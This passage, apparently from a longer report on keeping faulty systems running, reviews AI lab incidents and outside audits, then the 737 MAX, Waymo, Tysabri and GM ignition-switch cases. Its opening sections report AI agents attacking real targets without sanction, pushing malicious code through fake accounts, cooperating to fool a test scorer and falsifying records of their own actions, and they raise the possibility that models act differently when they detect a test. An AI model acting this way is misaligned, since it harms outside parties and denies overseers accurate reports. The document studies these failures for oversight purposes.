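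The comforting explanation was quicker to establish, because anyone who checked the network could see within a day that the machines were online, while finding out how the models treated the evidence took weeks of experiments. An organisation that explains itself promptly may therefore give the more innocent explanation without intending to mislead anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

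### Tests that never asked the right question

Anthropic audits its models before release, but those audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. It has since added one, which will probably catch a repeat of these incidents, but it is less clear how well it would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

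How dangerous a model looks depends heavily on who designs the test. Anthropic's search found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the gap is presumably because few of the runs in Anthropic's search seem to have had a working connection. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves once it can reach a real target.

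Newer models do better in such tests, but it is unclear why. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later models misbehaved in about 30 percent of runs. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training, or newer models may be better at noticing when someone is testing them. If they are mainly noticing the test, more testing of the same kind would produce more good results without making anyone safer. Carmakers faced a similar suspicion after regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests, although Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this deliberately.

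### Six days at OpenAI

An outside review should help with these problems, but how much depends on what the company lets the reviewers examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what its agents had done. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models.

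The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the software that scored their test. The agents had also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the researchers examined contained faked steps, all of them small trials.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. This was worth asking because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to cheat. But the question also shifted some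 attention from the company to the test. The agreement left out the questions that matter most for deciding whether OpenAI should keep running such agents: whether its safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether similar incidents had happened before.

The choice of data also affected the findings. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that their understanding of the agents' goals changed greatly once they had the fuller set. There is no sign that OpenAI meant the first selection to mislead. It invited the researchers back to fix such gaps, and when they traced 100 randomly chosen messages to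 the agents that wrote them, they concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity.

The three of them could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

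Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The objection is fair, even though the researchers were open about the limits of their investigation and praised OpenAI's staff for their help. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not that OpenAI had since made its tests safe, and the researchers never claimed otherwise.

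### The same conclusion for a different reason

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic examined the company's argument instead of an incident. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It gives several reasons, including that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities. It also claims that severe, widespread misalignment would be very unlikely to have escaped notice, citing its experience with earlier models as part of the evidence, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misbehaviour it considers more likely.

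Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

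This difference matters more than the shared conclusion. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well and watches it closely, some of that safety may carry over to the next model, but safety that depends on limited capability will not last as Anthropic tries to make its models more capable. A reader who knew only that an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic would miss this. Similarly, the Post Office's directors might have acted differently if they had seen why their lawyers were worried.

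The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the underlying records. The review was still useful because the internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with a conclusion in the company's February report, about AI systems automating research, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

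In November METR published work based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Deeper access probably made those conclusions more reliable, but it also meant readers had to take more of them on trust.

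That trust depends on METR's independence, which some critics doubt. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably forbid some of these relationships. METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic suggest that friendship has not stopped it from criticising the company, but friendly reviewers may still share a company's assumptions about which dangers are worth checking, and that would be harder to notice.

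### Why companies still assess themselves

Companies have good reasons to do much of this work in-house. The most obvious is that their staff can inspect the models, the training data and the internal messages, while Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for each set of records and could not run the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents involved. Companies also cannot realistically publish everything. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Preventing misuse is a stronger reason for withholding information than protecting commercial interests, but outsiders often cannot tell which one explains a particular omission.

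Internal teams are also faster than outside reviewers. Anthropic identified its first three incidents the day after it began looking, and OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model within days. But OpenAI didn't agree terms with its outside investigators until July 29, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An outside review can improve later decisions, but it will rarely be ready in time to be useful in deciding whether to stop a test already under way.

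Anthropic's September analysis is the best argument for relying on in-house experts. Researchers restarted the models partway through an incident and examined their internal activity, which would have been hard to do without the company's tools. Their findings overturned the company's earlier, more flattering account. This shows that in-house experts can reach unwelcome conclusions when their employer gives them time and lets them publish.

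Even so, the correction came six weeks after the original claim, and Anthropic had restarted its tests before it finished the analysis. Restarting was defensible if the new barriers worked, because the models could do little harm without an outside connection. But Anthropic was relying on those barriers while it was still working out why its models had attacked real targets. The fourth incident might have gone unnoticed if Anthropic had not been preparing records for METR. An organisation may search more carefully when it knows that outsiders will read the results.

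In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, hoping to combine inside knowledge with outside judgement. Anthropic says that such evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and METR will publish its conclusions. This could solve much of the access problem. But SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, so METR could find that a model was too dangerous to keep running and be unable to stop it.

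## How the risk of running on while a fix is prepared is calculated

An organisation can accept that its system has a dangerous fault and still argue for keeping the system in use until a fix is ready. The argument depends heavily on how long the fix will take, because a fault that would be intolerable over thirty years may do little harm in three months. Some organisations estimate the risk over the repair period and compare it with a fixed limit. Others compare it with the harm people would suffer from whatever they would use instead of the system.

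A calculated estimate of risk is easier to challenge than a manager's confidence, because anyone who can see the calculation can ask where each figure came from and how much the answer would change if that figure were wrong. But a calculation can also make a guess look like a measurement, particularly when it multiplies several well-established figures by one that nobody has measured.

### The American formula for aircraft

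When an airliner in service turns out to have a fault, FAA engineers estimate the risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. This section uses the version in a revised draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which the agency released for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The previous edition, from 2011, multiplies the same basic quantities.

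For a fault that strikes at random, and does not become more likely as parts age, the expected number of deaths is

R = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often the fault occurs, for example per flight hour |
| U, utilisation | Average hours each aircraft flies per day |
| Σ, number of airplanes | Aircraft that could have the fault |
| T, time | Days over which the engineer is calculating the risk |
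| CP, conditional probability | Chance that the fault, once it occurs, leads to a particular unsafe outcome, such as an uncontrolled crash |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Deaths per person on board when that outcome happens, including deaths on the ground |
| EO, exposed occupants | Average number of passengers and crew the aircraft can carry |

The first four terms give the expected number of faults, CP gives the share that end in an accident, and the last two give the deaths per accident. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours, and 500 aircraft each fly 10 hours a day for 200 days. That is a million hours, so the engineer expects one fault. If one fault in 100 causes a crash that kills all 150 people on board, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

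Engineers can also leave out EO and count "weighted events", in which a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5.

The FAA uses the formula with two values of T. When T is the remaining life of the fleet, the result helps show whether the fault needs a compulsory fix. The draft's guideline is 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events for smaller aircraft. When T is the time needed to design, approve and install the fix, the result is the risk of continuing to fly in the meantime. The guideline for this risk is also 3 deaths, but it drops to 1 when the FAA is trying to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

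Separate guidelines cover the risk to any one person. The FAA should consider urgent action if the chance of death is above one in a million per flight hour, and passenger flights should not operate if it is above one in 100,000.

A Corrective Action Review Board decides whether the FAA acts on these figures. It can consider other factors, although risk is supposed to come first. Staff may also skip steps in the wider process, which the FAA (2022) defends as a way to ensure that safety drives its actions instead of rigid procedures. Some discretion is sensible, since an engineer may know that a number is unreliable, but it also means that a bad result does not automatically ground an aircraft.

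### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the controls feel too light as the aircraft neared a stall. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more power while letting it rely on a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

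On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, ran out of control. The directive was the interim measure while Boeing rewrote the software. On November 27 Boeing officials told pilots at American Airlines that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019.

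According to FlightGlobal's dates, the FAA did its TARAM analysis on December 3, almost four weeks after the directive. The analysis projected 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The review board in Seattle considered the analysis on December 11, and the MAX kept flying. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13.

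The FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for about 30 years with no fix, when fewer than 400 had been delivered. The estimate was meant to show whether the fault needed fixing, and it clearly did, because 15.4 is 770 times the guideline of 0.02. The estimate did not measure whether the MAX could safely fly until July. The House committee is therefore not quite fair when it comes close to saying that the FAA expected a crash every two years and accepted it.

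The published figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is one per 9,350 aircraft-years. The fleet had about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by March, and Boeing was still delivering more. If it averaged 400 over the seven months from December to July, it would have flown about 233 aircraft-years. That gives a one in 40 chance of another crash before the fix, and nearly five expected deaths.

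This risk is too high under the guidelines in the 2025 draft. It exceeds the ordinary limit of 3 deaths and is almost five times the limit for preventing a second catastrophic accident. The board was using the earlier edition, so this does not prove that it broke its own rules. Still, a one in 40 chance of losing another full airliner to a known fault is a lot to accept for seven months of flying.

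The risk to each passenger looked much smaller. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, a passenger's chance of dying was about one in 28 million per flight hour. On these figures, boarding a single flight carried little risk, but the FAA was responsible for every flight.

### How many crews would cope

All of these results depend on the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). If one crew in 100 fails and 15.4 aircraft crash, about 1,540 crews must face the fault over the fleet's life. At that rate, two or three would have faced it before July. So the FAA's figures implied that the fault would probably happen again before the fix arrived, and that pilots would have to save the aircraft.

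The table shows what happens to the estimate if the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Crews that fail to cope | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.25 | 50 |

Flying until July looks acceptable in the top row but is indefensible in the bottom row. Even in the bottom row, the risk to an individual passenger is only about one in 2.8 million per flight hour. This is below the draft's level for considering urgent action, so the limit for individuals would not have stopped the MAX from flying.

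The FAA had little basis for choosing one row over another. The transport department's inspector general later found that the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to HSToday's summary. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, said in the Columbian article that he had once estimated a similar figure for another aircraft problem by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method takes something "that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

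Some evidence already pointed to a higher failure rate. Under the draft handbook, engineers should check their estimates against what has actually happened, and by December 2018 two crews were known to have faced the fault. The first, flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, coped with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of seeing a failure among the first two is about 2 percent. The FAA could reasonably reply that neither crew had received the warning, but the warning would then have had to reduce the failure rate enormously.

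Boeing had more worrying evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. On December 17, six days after the review board met, Boeing did tell the FAA that during development it had considered repeated MCAS activations no worse than a single one. Most of the fleet also lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed.

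Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to keep flying, telling the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system." Airlines do depend on pilots to handle engine failures and many other emergencies, but pilots practise engine failures in simulators. Boeing had worked hard to ensure that pilots moving from older 737s to the MAX would need no simulator training, and before the first crash it had not told them that MCAS existed.

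An engineer without good data can at least take the uncertainty into account. Suppose the engineer thinks failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are equally likely. The average is 5.5 in 100, so the expected number of deaths is five and a half times what the lower rate alone would give. Using only the lower rate therefore understates the risk, even if that rate has an even chance of being right.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, warns that leaving out uncertainty in the inputs can mislead decision-makers. The draft handbook now recommends recalculating with high and low values, and mentions human reliability in particular. But it also tells engineers not to pad their estimates, because exaggerated risks can draw limited staff away from worse problems. That rule is good for deciding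 which of many faults to work on first, but less suitable for deciding whether to keep flying an aircraft type just after a crash that killed 189 people, when the high estimate deserves considerable weight.

The estimate also allowed too little time for the fix. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, nearly two years after the estimate and more than three times the period it had allowed. Some of the extra time went on problems investigators found only after the grounding, so Boeing might have finished a simpler fix sooner. But expected deaths rise in proportion to T, and an organisation that wants to keep a system running has a reason to believe the repair will be short.

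On the December figures, the chance of another crash by March 10 was about one in 100. The second crash does not by itself prove that the estimate was wrong, but a crash that soon would have been nearly ten times as likely if one crew in ten failed. The crash was also a direct test of the interim measure. According to Ethiopian investigators, the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the directive told them to, but could not move the stabiliser by hand and later turned the power back on.

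An FAA engineer then estimated that the risk of a further crash was 13 times the agency's standard, with a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. The December figures imply a chance of less than 1 percent for the same period. Officials set the new estimate aside because a lack of detailed flight data had kept it from going through management review. They also had real doubts about the cause because, as AVweb reports from the inspector general's findings, the first data from Ethiopia were hard to interpret and some information suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. Those doubts were a reason to distrust the estimate, but hardly a reason to keep the planes flying before the cause was known.

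The FAA could also have reduced the risk without grounding the whole fleet, by halting deliveries of the MAX in December. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. A halt would have kept the fleet at no more than about 300 aircraft instead of an average of 400, and cut the expected deaths by at least a quarter. It would have been far less disruptive than grounding aircraft that airlines were already using.

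Outsiders still cannot check how the FAA chose its figure for pilots. The agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the National Academies' committee. The committee found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in TARAM and recommended that the agency appoint several. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed.

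### What people would use instead

A fixed limit doesn't account for what people do when a system stops. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Stopping a system that is safer than what people would use instead can therefore lead to more deaths, even if the system has a serious fault.

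This argument was weak for the MAX. Airlines could move most passengers to other aircraft, which did not have MCAS, so grounding the fleet mainly cost money. The argument is stronger for a medicine that prevents disability, or for a driverless car that replaces a worse human driver.

Running on has to be compared with a realistic alternative. An organisation may present the choice as one between carrying on unchanged and shutting down completely. But the losses from a complete shutdown are a poor argument against a partial one, which could keep most of the benefit by restricting the system only where the fault is dangerous.

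### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, a software fault sometimes made cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, slow or stop for a bus and then drive past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car moved off while a student was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

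In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, until it could show that its cars would obey the law. The district said five of the violations had happened after Waymo claimed to have improved the software. Waymo kept its cars running. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that the cars should behave better around buses, but said they had about one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers.

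If that figure is right, it is a serious argument for keeping Waymo in business. Suppose human drivers would injure 12 pedestrians over some distance and Waymo's cars would injure one. The bus fault would have to cause 11 more injuries before the public would be better off with human drivers. Waymo riders would usually travel by car anyway, so taking every Waymo off the road could easily lead to more injuries.

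The district had asked only for a pause during certain hours, and judging that request requires knowing what happens around school buses. The overall figure covers all kinds of streets at all times of day, and a car can be very good at avoiding pedestrians in general and still repeatedly make one dangerous mistake. Injury crashes are also a poor measure of this fault, because a car that passes a bus when no child is crossing injures nobody.

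State school-transport officials estimate that human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, about 40 million times a school year. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's rate might well be lower, but its pedestrian record doesn't show that.

The district's police made a different comparison. They said that 98 percent of drivers ticketed once for passing a bus were never ticketed for it again, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing buses. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives the whole fleet and encounters far more buses than any one person does. But a human driver's bad habit affects only one car, while a software fault can appear in every car until the company fixes it, although one good update can correct them all.

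Waymo could have paused less of its service than the district requested. Stopping all service on school mornings and afternoons would have put many passengers into human-driven cars during busy hours, which is a real drawback. Keeping cars away from schools and bus routes at those times would have reduced that drawback and still removed much of the danger. Waymo could also have required a human check before a car passed any stopped bus. Its general safety record was not a reason to reject such measures.

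Waymo relied on a software patch, which it installed across the fleet by mid-November 2025. In December it filed a voluntary recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. No car had to leave the road, so the recall mostly recorded a fix that Waymo considered finished. California had suspended the driverless permits of a rival, Cruise, in 2023, but Waymo's cars continued to operate.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the patch had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete.

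That is damaging, but it does not show that the patch was useless. Suppose NHTSA's records covered three months of school before the patch and nine months after it, and the number of cars stayed the same. If the patch had done nothing, 75 percent of the incidents would have happened after it. If it had halved the rate, the figure would still be 60 percent. A growing fleet would raise both figures. To tell a useless patch from a partly successful one, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

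The incidents do show that the fix did not remove the fault. Waymo had justified continuing partly by saying the software now worked, so it should have reconsidered a pause as soon as the repaired cars began passing buses again. A company that keeps operating after a patch should decide in advance how many repeat incidents would make it stop. That number should have been very low for a fault that puts children at risk and that Waymo said it had already corrected.

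### The return of Tysabri

The decision to accept a known danger from Tysabri (natalizumab), a drug for multiple sclerosis, has held up well. In multiple sclerosis the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, and Tysabri keeps immune cells out of them. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales and clinical trials because two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. One of the two had died. When the companies re-examined earlier cases, they found a third case of PML, in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease.

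Tarek Yousry and colleagues reported in 2006 that doctors had looked for further cases by evaluating 3,116 people who had taken Tysabri in trials for an average of about 18 months. An expert panel reviewed 44 suspected cases and confirmed none of them. The three cases already known gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

Patients could compare this with a measured benefit. In a two-year trial, disability worsened and stayed worse in 29 percent of patients on placebo but only 17 percent of those on Tysabri. For every 1,000 people treated, about 120 fewer would have lasting deterioration, while roughly one, and perhaps three, would develop PML. PML is much worse than most of the deterioration the drug prevents, so not everyone could decide by comparing these numbers alone. But many people with multiple sclerosis could reasonably accept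 the risk, and some of them urged the FDA's advisers to let them. The advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back.

Tysabri returned in June 2006 with restrictions. Patients had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system, because both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also been taking interferon. The FDA generally recommended it only for people who had not done well on other treatments. In the United States, every doctor, infusion centre and patient had to join a registry. Patients had to confirm that they understood the risk, staff checked them for symptoms before each infusion, and doctors reported on them at set intervals.

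Much of this was easier than it would have been for an airliner or a taxi. Patients who took the risk also received the benefit, and they could refuse the drug. Passengers on the MAX in early 2019 mostly did not know about the danger, and a child getting off a school bus has no say in whether a Waymo comes past. The companies had also withdrawn the drug before working out the risk, so they had time to look for missed cases without exposing more people. But the delay left patients without an effective treatment for more than a year.

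The justification for keeping Tysabri on the market could be tested because the companies and the FDA had stated the risk of PML, about 1 in 1,000 with a range, and set up a way to find out if that was wrong. Doctors could diagnose PML and had to report it, and the registry recorded how many Americans were taking the drug, so investigators could calculate a rate instead of just counting cases. If PML had turned out to affect 1 patient in 100, the justification would have failed publicly.

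By the end of February 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients treated with Tysabri worldwide, or 2.1 in 1,000, according to Gary Bloomgren and colleagues. That was twice the central estimate from 2006 but still inside the published range, although many of these patients had taken the drug for longer. One of the original safeguards proved inadequate, because from 2008 onwards people taking Tysabri on its own also developed PML. With this many cases, researchers could see who was most at risk. The risk was below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 in 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on Tysabri for more than two years. Doctors could now test for the antibodies and advise the patients in most danger to consider another drug.

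## How committees and decision rights affect whether a system is stopped

The experts who voted unanimously to bring back Tysabri could only advise the FDA, which made the decision. Many organisations divide the work similarly, so what happens after an incident depends partly on decision rights, the rules on who may stop a system and who may approve restarting it. A group that understands a danger well may have no right to act on it, and news of the danger may never reach someone who does.

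A good safety committee has advantages over leaving the decision to one engineer, who may miss something important and never have to explain why. The committee brings together people who each understand part of the system. It can include members whose careers do not depend on the launch date, and it can keep a record of what they knew and why they decided as they did.

But committees also tend to delay. When several people share responsibility, each can assume that someone else will press the matter. Members can refer a problem to another body and feel they have dealt with it. They can also wait for engineers to find the root cause, although good evidence of danger is often enough to justify a stop. Some committees, like the monitoring board in the Vioxx trial, can only advise. The FAA board that reviewed the 737 MAX had more influence, but it did not consider the risk analysis until six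 weeks after the first crash.

Whether a system is stopped also depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Suppose three groups review a dangerous system, and each has an 80 percent chance of recognising that it should stop. If all three must agree, they stop it only about 51 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop it, it is stopped more than 99 percent of the time. But letting any one group stop a system also causes more false alarms. If each group would wrongly stop a safe system 5 percent of the time, the chance of a needless stop rises to about 14 percent. Real groups influence each other, so the differences would be smaller in practice.

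### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 a GM engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned much more easily than GM's specification allowed. A knee, a pothole or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars, and did not begin to recall them until February 2014.

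GM's board then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that GM's engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. Those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

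GM's Vehicle and Process Integration Review should have noticed that the faulty ignition switch affected other parts of the car. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes how this committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that someone would recognise such effects. In March 2005 engineers showed it two "Best Solutions" for the key problem, and neither involved improving the switch. As an interim measure, GM had already told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but drivers who never spoke to a dealer about the problem would not have heard this advice.

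GM's engineers thought a driver whose car stalled could still steer it to the side of the road. In June 2004 NHTSA had told the company that this kind of argument did not necessarily excuse it from a recall if a fault was unusually common. But GM classed the stalls as a customer convenience problem. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a consultancy's digest of the Valukas report, GM staff consistently said that cost should not affect how they dealt with a safety problem, but it could decide what they did about a convenience problem. A list of documents published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) records that GM closed its 2004 problem report because no solution was an "acceptable business case".

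Under a rule that cost must never matter for safety, an engineer who calls a fault a safety problem commits the company to fixing it at any price, so colleagues have a reason to classify it as something else. GM's accounting strengthened this incentive. Aerossurance reports that managers who wanted a change that also affected other models became responsible for the cost in those models too.

In May 2005 engineers opened another report and agreed on a plug for existing keys, a redesigned key for new cars and, later, a stronger switch. GM did not introduce the redesigned key until 2009. Valukas testified that the company had treated the issue as a matter of convenience and was in a dispute with its supplier (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). In October 2005 an employee whose Chevrolet Impala had stalled after hitting a pothole warned colleagues of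 a serious safety problem and wrote that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014.

By 2007 the concern had shifted from stalling to airbags. NHTSA staff mentioned to GM that airbags in Cobalts and Ions were failing to inflate. GM's product investigators, whose job was to find the causes of such problems, declined to take up the matter, and it passed to an investigator working with the legal department. He kept a chart of the crashes but was not among those who decided on recalls. Aerossurance reports that nobody told him what to produce or by when. He collected cases for about two years, and little else happened.

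Lawyers saw the pattern too. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, reports that GM's safety lawyers and litigation lawyers both sat on committees that decided whether to settle claims. A committee with that job can handle every case competently and still leave the defective cars on the road. By 2011, outside lawyers had warned GM that it might face punitive damages for leaving the problem so long.

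GM's investigators were also waiting for a root cause. Airbag failures were common in older Cobalts but not in cars from the 2008 model year onwards, and nobody could explain the difference. DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number. When an investigator asked him whether the switch had changed, he said it had not. According to a passage of the Valukas report quoted by WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, investigators looked for one solution that would cover every model year, which delayed them by two and a half years.

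GM could have acted before it knew the root cause. The crash records already showed that the older cars were more dangerous, so GM could have recalled those and investigated the newer ones separately. Knowing the root cause is important for choosing the right repair, and a recall with the wrong repair may achieve little. But GM could have warned drivers in the meantime, and it knew that a lighter key ring reduced the danger.

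An expert working for a dead driver's family took apart two switches and found that the part had been changed. GM learned of this in April 2013 but took another ten months to announce a recall. When the committee that decided on recalls considered the case in December, its members had not been told about the deaths and felt no urgency, Aerossurance reports. GM began the recall about six weeks later. NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014) records 619,122 cars in the first notice, and the total later reached about 2.6 million. GM had counted 13 deaths by then, and a compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

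### The nod, the salute and the missing minutes

Valukas wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility", according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. His witnesses described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others. Another witness, Mary Barra, who became chief executive just before the recall, described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out.

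The phrases are fairly weak evidence. Aerossurance points out that although others at GM recognised them, the report gave no evidence that the behaviour was widespread. Most large companies probably have similar phrases. The missing records are a more serious finding. Several employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, and for many meetings there was no clear record of who attended or what they decided. Such records would have made it harder for people to agree to a plan and then not carry it out.

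Committees were only part of the problem at GM. The company held too many meetings when it had to replace the switch, but it had also scrutinised the part too little when approving it. DeGiorgio approved the original switch alone and later changed it without telling the investigators. A competent review could have caught both mistakes.

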